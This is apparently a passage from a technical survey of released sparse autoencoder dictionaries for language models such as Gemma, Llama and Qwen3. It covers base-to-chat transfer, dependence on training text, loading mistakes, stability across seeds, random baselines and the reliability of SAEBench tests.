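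The base-model dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as the chat-model ones, but the gap in FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes the weight of existing features and adds some new ones with little effect on next-token prediction. Missing those new features would increase FVU more than the loss. If this is right, a low delta loss doesn't show that a dictionary is suitable for studying chat behavior. Google DeepMind's later test on harmful requests is consistent with this, since further training on chat data improved the SAE probes.

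Delta loss is even less informative on user prompts, where replacing activations sometimes lowered the chat model's loss. Lieberum and colleagues attribute this to chat training, which teaches a model to write good replies but not to predict what users type.

Zhengfu He and colleagues applied Llama Scope to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. At layer 15, the wide dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 in the base model on ordinary text. They note that predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to errors, so the smaller increase doesn't mean a better fit.

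Only the dictionaries for the last layer failed on the instruction-tuned model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right. Base-model dictionaries worked on the instruction-tuned version at five layers from 1 to 23. At layer 27, the deepest one tested, they damaged its predictions noticeably more than dictionaries trained on that version did. Training separate dictionaries for chat models may matter most at the last layer.

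Transfer from base to chat models also failed in the middle of the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights changed unusually much during chat training. In Mistral 7B, it failed mainly on the outlier tokens, which made up less than 1% of the total. Training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations largely fixed the Mistral failures.

### Dependence on the training text

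A dictionary trained on the right model may still lack the concepts a user needs. Refusal is a good test because researchers already know a direction for it. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) summarizes earlier work showing that steering along this direction can make a chat model refuse or comply.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B with web text could not reconstruct the refusal direction from a few interpretable latents. The latent most closely related to refusal was too general and steered the model less well than the refusal direction. Either the SAEs had not learned the relevant concepts or they had spread them across many latents. Training a new SAE on the same language model with conversations gave better results, so the difference came from the text.

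The Qwen3 suite from XinYang He and colleagues may share this weakness, because they trained it on web pages. They did not compare its refusal latent with one from a dictionary trained on conversations.

The same problem occurs with specialist text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Gemma Scope with SAEs trained only on clinical text, using Gemma 2 9B and the error analysis from Engels and colleagues. The clinical SAEs left smaller errors that were mostly nonlinear. More of Gemma Scope's error was linearly predictable, as one would expect if it had no latents for some clinical concepts. A general suite has to divide its latents among many subjects instead of using nearly all of them on one, as a specialist dictionary can.

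A latent may also work in one domain and fail in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether Gemma 2's SAE latents could identify questions the model can answer. Probes on the residual stream did better than the latents within each domain, and the latents transferred inconsistently to new domains. A user who picks a latent using one set of questions therefore needs to test it on other sets before relying on it.

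### Other languages and long texts

Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on several parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Gemma Scope did best on DeepMind's mathematics problems, which are highly formulaic, and worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. They attribute the poor result on Europarl to the mostly English training data.

This is plausible, but delta loss also depends on how sensitive the model is to reconstruction errors in each kind of text. Gemma's predictions might be easier to disrupt in other languages even if the reconstructions are equally accurate. Measuring FVU for each language would help separate the two explanations. Individual latents can also be specific to English, as with the "living room" latent that did not fire on the French phrase.

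Zhengfu He and colleagues trained Llama Scope on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested it on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. At layer 15, the squared error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. The error had roughly levelled off by then. These results suggest the dictionaries remain usable at this length, but the test covered only one layer, and Llama 3.1 accepts texts 16 times longer.

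An increase in L0 can itself be a sign that an input is unlike the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) finds that such inputs activate more latents and often have larger reconstruction errors. Its experiments on Llama 3.1 8B used a dictionary from Goodfire. The study used only SAEs with an L1 penalty because their number of active latents can vary freely. A TopK dictionary can't activate more latents on unfamiliar text, so a larger error would be the only warning.

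### Loading mistakes

Loading a dictionary incorrectly can also make it perform badly. These mistakes often produce no error message, since the vectors have the expected length even when their values are wrong.

| Mistake | Cause |
|---|---|
| Encoding the start token | Training left it out, and its activation can be far larger than the others |
| Running the model without a start token | In some models, extreme activations then appear on ordinary tokens |
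| Using the wrong site | Names such as "MLP output" can refer to a vector before or after normalization |
| Normalizing twice | The released weights already include the scaling |
| Skipping a normalization | Some suites require users to rescale each activation first |
| Using Gemma Scope's transcoders with an unmodified model | They expect a different form of the MLP's input |

The start token causes problems both when users encode it and when they leave it out of the prompt. Delisle and Tan found that, after they excluded the first position, the main direction in Llama 3.1 8B still accounted for 91% of the variance when the prompt had no start token, compared with 3% when it had one. Gemma 2 2B did not have this problem. The safe procedure for the Gemma and Llama suites is to include the start token when running the model and discard its activation before encoding.

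Activation sites are easy to confuse in Gemma 2 because the model normalizes both the input and the output of each attention and MLP block. Gemma Scope's MLP dictionaries take the output after this normalization, while its attention dictionaries take the head outputs before the final linear map and the normalization. Layer numbers can also be off by one, because layers are counted from 0 and a residual-stream dictionary for layer 12 applies after that layer.

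Suppose training divided activations by 10, and a latent has a threshold of 6 and an encoder bias of zero in the released weights. If a raw activation gives it a pre-activation of 9, it fires. If the user also divides the activation by 10, thereby normalizing twice, the pre-activation falls to 0.9 and the latent stays off. The same happens to most other latents, so the reconstruction is little more than the decoder bias.

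OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 have the opposite requirement. Users must subtract the average of each activation's coordinates and rescale the result before encoding it.

Gemma Scope's transcoders need a modified version of the language model. Gemma's normalization includes multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. Before training the transcoders, Lieberum and colleagues moved these gains into the MLP's weights, which leaves the model's output unchanged but alters the transcoder's input. Their paper includes code for loading Gemma 2 2B in this form with the TransformerLens library.

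A simple way to catch most of these mistakes is to run the dictionary on ordinary text and compare its L0 and FVU with the published values. The passages should be about as long as those used in training. Although Delisle and Tan loaded the Llama Scope dictionaries correctly, L0 on their 128-token passages was only 29 to 35 instead of 50.

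## Comparisons with other training runs and random controls

A correctly loaded dictionary with good scores may still be one of many that fit a model's activations about equally well. If so, its latents partly reflect arbitrary training choices, and a clearly labelled latent might not match any concept the model uses. Researchers have tested this by retraining from another starting point, changing the dictionary's width, replacing the language model with an untrained one, and fixing part of the dictionary at random values.

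### Training again from a different seed

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

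The latents of two such dictionaries come in different orders, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose dictionary A has two latents, dictionary B has two, and their similarities are as follows:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.10.

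Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries with 131,072 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

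Some unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second run had a similarity to it of only about 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words. On average, though, latents shared by more runs had better labels.

Overlap fell as width or $K$ increased and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. The 30% result is the closest available guide to Llama Scope's wider dictionaries, which have the same width and were trained with TopK on a closely related model, though it was not measured on them.

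Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every Gemma Scope SAE from the same seed, so comparing these SAEs with each other can't show how much their latents depend on the seed. If latents in neighbouring layers match well, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

### How much the unstable latents matter

The most detailed reply comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each latent $i$ in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar decoder direction:

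$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

The average was about 0.75. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The table compares three SAE designs at similar L0. "Stable" latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
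|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU, the design in both Gemma Scope suites, had about a third as many unstable latents as TopK here, with nearly the same accuracy.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable latents, taking four times as many unstable ones because they fire less often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Of the labels for unstable latents, 39% mentioned a substring, such as "wr" at the start of a word, compared with 11% for stable latents.

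The unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they spanned similar subspaces. A simulation showed how this can happen, using 80 features spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions within a plane can reconstruct the same activations, and each run learned a different set. A dictionary that lacks a counterpart for some latent may therefore still contain the same information, divided differently among its latents. The simulation doesn't show that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

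This reply is reassuring about a dictionary as a whole, but less so for someone studying one rare concept, because rare latents are the least likely to reappear in another training run. More training helps only up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Too little training is a bigger problem, and the usual benchmarks may not reveal it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared BatchTopK dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, trained on fewer tokens, with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the reference, but only 29% of the latents strictly matched latents in the reference, up from 2% with 5 million tokens. Low-budget releases such as Qwen3.8-27B-Scope, with 110 million tokens per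 dictionary, may therefore score well and still contain many latents that would not appear in another run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

### Moving latents between widths

If a dictionary listed a model's own concepts, widening it should add missing concepts and leave the others unchanged. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with a technique called stitching. A reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so a latent from a wide dictionary can be added to a narrow one. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrow dictionary lacked, whereas a rise means that the information was already there and is now counted twice.

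"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes eight dictionaries trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. It counts a latent in a wider dictionary as new if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the narrower one. Adding new latents to the narrower dictionary usually lowered its error, while adding the others usually raised it. The 1,536-latent dictionary had 657 new latents compared with the 768-latent one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%.

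The remaining latents overlapped with latents in the narrow dictionary and could replace them. Some were cases of ordinary feature splitting, but others resembled several narrow latents at once. This fits Lieberum and colleagues' worry that sparsity favors latents for combinations of concepts. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a narrow dictionary has six latents for three colors and three shapes, while a wider one has a latent for each of the nine combinations without learning any new colors or shapes.

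The same approach worked on two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16K and 32K latents, although the similarity cutoff between new and overlapping latents was 0.4 instead of 0.7. In GPT-2, 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same width, so seed dependence can't explain most of the difference between widths. This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, probably in part because the GPT-2 dictionaries used ReLU.

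To look for combined concepts directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four to represent each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, given only descriptions of a latent's parts, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

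The four wrong options in that test were random latents, so a rough match in topic was often enough to pick the right one. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. These results show that many latents resemble combinations of broader ones, but not that GPT-2 itself builds "Einstein" from these parts.

### Latents that persist as dictionaries grow

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if a model combines a fixed set of sparse features, wider dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. The result requires a suitable L0 and features that don't always occur together. Changes with width would then be compatible with a single underlying set of features.

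The experiments used TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match of at least 0.7 in all five wider dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal components, the directions of greatest variance, the overlap between collections was at most 15%.

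Peng and colleagues also found that splitting can reverse as dictionaries get wider. In a dictionary with 512 latents, the latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24%, because a more specific latent had taken over. At much greater widths, a general latent for "a" returned. The dip disappeared when the narrower dictionaries could use as many active latents as the widest ones. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that having few active latents (a low L0) causes many of these faults.

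The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, since both find that wider dictionaries keep many old latents and add new ones, and neither finds a width at which the set of latents is complete. It is unclear how far the 70% figure applies to the released suites, because Peng and colleagues did not test the residual stream of a text-generating model, and even Gemma Scope's narrowest dictionaries have four times as many latents. The share could be lower at that width, since common features are more likely to persist.

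### Dictionaries for untrained models

An untrained language model has learned no concepts, so a dictionary trained on its activations should be harder to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on each original model and on several randomized versions. Some versions had all their weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, some kept the original embeddings but had all other weights randomized, and some were copies saved before training. As a control, they fed a trained model new random noise in place of each token's embedding.

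The labels of 100 latents per dictionary were scored with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the trained version scored higher than the randomized one. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and randomized versions of a one-layer model.

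One explanation is that a random network still passes on information about its input. If the word "Paris" always produces a similar activation, a latent can fire on that word alone and get an excellent label. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v$$

Here $q_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but generally stayed lower in randomized ones, so the randomized models' latents did not become more abstract with depth. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not sufficient evidence of something learned. A latent that fires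 on many different tokens and still has an accurate label is better evidence.

Stability across seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many labels still scored well. Delta loss can't serve as a test here because a random network predicts text badly with or without the reconstruction.

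Google DeepMind's control for Gemma Scope randomized the dictionary instead of the language model. The control's low score shows that training the dictionary matters for the labels, but it doesn't show that the labels depend on what the language model learned.

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a dictionary performs when training can't fully adjust it, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 500 million tokens of training text. In one baseline, they froze the decoder directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder directions at random values. In the third, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

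The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each probe used a single latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps latents between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether this changes the country the model gives without changing other facts, such as the language.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
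|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In an automatic labelling test on 200 latents, the SAE whose decoder was kept close to its initial values scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on tests like this aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

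The paper's summary says that the baselines match trained SAEs, but it picks the best baseline separately for each measure. In the table, the fixed-decoder baseline comes closest to trained SAEs on probing and the restricted-decoder baseline comes closest on editing, but neither does well on both. With three seeds per dictionary, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The paper's own results are therefore good evidence against the claim that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

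The baselines are also less random than they sound. Two of the three have a fully trained encoder, which determines when a latent fires, and both labelling and probing depend on when latents fire. In the third, where the encoder is fixed rather than trained, only about 30% of the BatchTopK latents had labels scoring above 0.7.

Even the restricted decoder can learn a lot. If $r$ is a random starting direction and $u$ is a direction at right angles to it, the rule allows

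$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u.$$

Training can set $u$ to any direction that meets the right-angle condition, so $d$ can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. This rules out a close match with the feature, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 could still be useful for editing.

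A tighter limit of 0.95 reduced the variance explained to 0.691, and the scores were 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for editing. These two practical tests are therefore less sensitive than reconstruction to the quality of the directions.

Two other findings fit with the earlier tests. After a tenth of its training, an ordinary JumpReLU dictionary still had many decoder directions with similarities near 0.8 to their starting values, which would help explain why seeds matter. In a simulation with 3,200 known features that differed in frequency, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The bias toward common features agrees with Peng and colleagues' theory, and the low recovery rates show that a dictionary can reconstruct well while missing most features.

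### What an index number identifies

Papers often refer to a latent by its number, as in "latent 6510", which is its position in one dictionary. The same number in another dictionary usually belongs to an unrelated latent, so a reader also needs the release, site, layer, width and L0 to find the right one.

With these details, anyone can repeat an experiment on exactly the same direction. If removing that direction makes a model refuse less often, as Ferrando and colleagues found for their "unknown entity" latent, the result holds even if a run with another seed wouldn't find the direction. The claim that the model has one distinct unit for the concept needs more support, such as a similar latent in other runs. Claims that a model lacks a concept are weaker still, because a wider dictionary might have a latent for deception, for example, even if a narrow one doesn't.

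A high label score shows that a latent fires predictably, but that pattern could come from the input text alone. A paper that claims a latent represents something abstract should also show that the latent fires across varied wording or has the expected effect on the output. If the evidence is a probing or editing score, a partly random dictionary is a useful comparison. Users of a downloaded suite would have to train this baseline themselves, and Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per dictionary on one A100 GPU.

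Checking another seed takes much less compute for settings where Gemma Scope 2 includes extra training runs. A user can load a second dictionary, find the latent with the most similar encoder and decoder directions, and see whether it fires on the same text. One extra run is a coarse test, since a latent that reappears in half of all runs would pass it half the time. A match between the base and chat dictionaries can't replace this test, because McDougall and colleagues made the chat versions by continuing to train the base ones. No published study appears to use Gemma Scope 2's extra seeds for this check, so the share of its latents that would reappear in a second run remains unknown.

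## Whether the suites standardized research or narrowed it

A public suite lets different groups study the same latents and compare their results directly. It could also steer research towards whichever models, layers and widths the suite covers best. There is evidence of both effects.

### Shared tools and defaults

Much of the standardization came from software. SAELens loads dictionaries from many groups in the same way, and McDougall and colleagues give SAELens code as the way to load Gemma Scope 2. For the first Gemma Scope, SAELens also has "canonical" releases, which preselect one sparsity level (L0) for each layer and width so that users don't have to choose among about five dictionaries. But many papers may therefore share an L0 that nobody chose for their tasks, and L0 can affect how often latents miss or mix concepts.

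The recommended width of 262K for Gemma Scope 2 applies only to finding concepts. For circuit tracing, Google DeepMind notes that users may prefer a width of 16K because wider transcoders can require a great deal of computation.

Teaching material has also relied on these suites. ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers, built exercises on the 2024 dictionaries, and Google DeepMind announced that the exercises would switch to Gemma Scope 2. The online demo by McDougall and colleagues still links beginners to the original Gemma Scope tutorial, so they may continue to start with Gemma 2.

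Neuronpedia also publishes results from a common set of tests, a benchmark called SAEBench. For example, its *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists an automatic labelling score of 0.83 for one Gemma Scope dictionary, along with the test settings.

### What SAEBench measures

Before *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), most papers on new SAE designs judged them mainly by reconstruction accuracy at a given L0. *SAEBench* combined eight tests in one program. Testing a dictionary with 16K latents takes about 110 minutes on one consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of setup.

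| Test | What a good dictionary does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Preserves the language model's next-token predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Has latents whose labels predict which passages activate them |
| Sparse probing | Identifies a profession, language or topic from 1, 2 or 5 latents |
| Absorption | Represents a word's first letter with the main latents for that letter |
| RAVEL | Lets a researcher change one fact about a city or person without changing others |
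| Unlearning | Lets a researcher remove hazardous biology knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Lets a researcher remove an unwanted cue from a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Uses separate latents for separate classes |

SCR automates the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions. It trains a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on balanced data:

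$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the change, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If these are 0.62, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is $0.18/0.33 \approx 0.55$.

TPP trains one probe per class and switches off the latents chosen for one class at a time. If switching off the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 0.03, the score for that class is 0.17. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would give good dictionaries negative scores.)

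Unlike the original absorption test by Chanin and colleagues, SAEBench's version also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing information, and it works at every layer. For a word starting with S, if the main latents for S contribute 3 units along the probe's direction for S and absorbing latents contribute 1, absorption is $1/4$. SAEBench reports one minus the average, so higher is better. Its scores therefore can't be compared with the original study's absorption rates.

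### Why SAEBench needed its own dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know how an SAE's design affects its quality. They couldn't learn this from Gemma Scope alone, because its SAEs all use JumpReLU and Google DeepMind trained the wider ones on more text, so width and training length vary together.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained over 200 dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The dictionaries covered seven designs, including ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, with widths of 4K, 16K and 65K and target L0 values from 20 to 640. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. This makes the comparison of designs fairer, but the training runs were an eighth as long as Gemma Scope's shortest.

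The ranking by reconstruction differed from the rankings on other tests. In dictionaries with 65K latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK preserved Gemma's predictions best, while Matryoshka came fifth of seven. Yet Matryoshka did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at an L0 between 40 and 200. ReLU dictionaries were the worst at preserving predictions, but those with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores.

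Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve practical performance. Their experiments clearly show that the tests give conflicting results, but provide less evidence about practical use. The researchers describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic tests, and simpler baselines beat SAEs on several tasks. Unlearning is closer to a real application, but Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one existing dataset for the test to be meaningful.

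They also tested Gemma Scope's own dictionaries, with 16K to about a million latents, at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Wider dictionaries preserved predictions better and had more accurate labels, but did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. Results also varied substantially between layers, so a finding from layer 12 may not hold at layer 19. In both models, for example, unlearning scores were close to zero at the deepest layer tested, whatever the width.

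### Whether the common tests are reliable

SAEBench had become the de facto standard by 2026, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). To measure noise, Chanin ran its tests five times with different random seeds on the canonical Gemma Scope dictionary with 65K latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary stayed the same, so any variation came from the tests. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two dictionaries tested once each must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

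| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The sae-probes test, added later, uses the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five datasets. A difference of 0.05 would be meaningful on this test but could easily be noise on TPP with 50 latents.

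A more serious problem than noise is that SCR and TPP can give higher scores to less-trained dictionaries. Chanin trained four dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that comparisons break down at 500 latents, and used 20 for their main results. But even with only ten latents removed, SCR fell during training for two of Chanin's four dictionaries. On synthetic data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with a dictionary's true quality when many latents were removed.

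Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP. This weakens the case for Matryoshka training, since they are two of the five tests on which it did best. The other three are more reliable, although Chanin did not audit one of them, the absorption test.

Most of the tests also could not distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven were reconstruction measures, and the others were two versions of sae-probes and the overall RAVEL score. A researcher who tries a small change to the training method and runs SAEBench once could therefore mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the change.

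### Concentration on a few models and layers

Nobody appears to have published a count of which released dictionaries researchers use. The table lists eleven studies that used dictionaries from the Gemma Scope suites, and it favors well-known papers and papers that evaluate SAEs.

| Study | Year | Model | Layers | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | 0 to 17 | 16K, 65K |
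| Farrell and colleagues | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 16K |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | Mainly 12 | 16K |
| Paulo, Mallen and colleagues | 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | Several | 16K, 131K |
| Hanna and colleagues | 2025 | Gemma 2 2B | All (transcoders) | 16K |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 2025 | Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 16K, 131K, 1M |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 2025 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 5, 12, 19; 9, 20, 31 | 16K to 1M |
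| Leask and colleagues | 2025 | Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 16K, 32K |
| Sun and colleagues | 2025 | Gemma 2 2B | All | 16K |
| Chanin | 2026 | Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 65K |
| Chopra | 2026 | Gemma 3 1B | 7, 13, 22 | 16K to 262K |

Eight of the eleven studies used Gemma 2 2B. Ten used dictionaries with 16K latents, the smallest width available, and four of those used only that width. Some other studies covered more models, but often the same ones. Ferrando and colleagues, Engels and colleagues, and Liu and Deng all used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

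The contents of the suites explain part of this pattern. For Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope has a dictionary with 32K latents only at layer 12, so Leask and colleagues could compare 16K with 32K only at that layer. All of Gemma Scope's transcoders have 16K latents, so Hanna and colleagues could not choose another width. The dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B cover only layers 9, 20 and 31, and AxBench used two of those layers.

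Even researchers who trained their own dictionaries, and so could have used another layer or model, often chose layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann, Narayanaswamy, Ghosh, Korznikov, Karvonen and their colleagues did so, as did Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, and Chanin again in the 2026 audit. They may have wanted results comparable with earlier work, and a model with about two billion parameters also takes little compute to study.

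The common tests also encourage researchers to focus on base models. Most SAEBench tests work with base models, and Chanin left the unlearning test out of the audit because it needs a chat model. Chanin's audit, from May 2026, still relied on Gemma 2, which came out in mid-2024, even though Gemma Scope 2 had released dictionaries for Gemma 3 five months earlier. Some researchers did switch, as Chopra's study and the work on agent memory show.

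SAEBench gives a reason to worry about relying on one model. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on spurious correlation removal (SCR) in Gemma 2 2B, but not in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents professions and similar concepts less well. Larger or newer models could also differ from Gemma 2 2B, but a benchmark centered on Gemma 2 2B wouldn't reveal this.

### Groups that trained their own dictionaries

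Some researchers trained their own dictionaries when no released one suited their question. Solinsky and Pakhomov did so for the embedding matrices of Gemma and Llama, and another group for clinical text. These groups could still use the released suites as a starting point or for comparison.

XinYang He and colleagues say they trained a suite on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models partly because few open SAEs were available. They still followed Gemma Scope closely, including its threshold window of 0.001. In this case, Gemma Scope standardized the method without limiting the choice of model. However, the team had only 14 data-center GPUs, which probably limited its coverage of the 8B model.

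Zhenghao He and colleagues studied reasoning using released SAEs for four models (Gemma Scope 2 for two Gemma models and Goodfire's SAEs for two Llama models) and trained their own for two Qwen3 models. The main effect appeared with SAEs from all three sources, so it is unlikely to depend on how any one suite was made. Amplifying one latent raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46.7% to 88.8% in Llama 3.3 70B, and from 7.9% to 60.6% in Qwen3-0.6B.

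### Goodfire's hosted dictionaries

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in September 2024, presented a chat website where visitors could amplify or suppress latents in Llama 3 8B without downloading an SAE. The company trained the SAE on real chat conversations because SAEs trained on web text or on a base model had not transferred as well to chat. It suspected that many latents that influence a chat model's behavior fire on the special tokens that structure a conversation.

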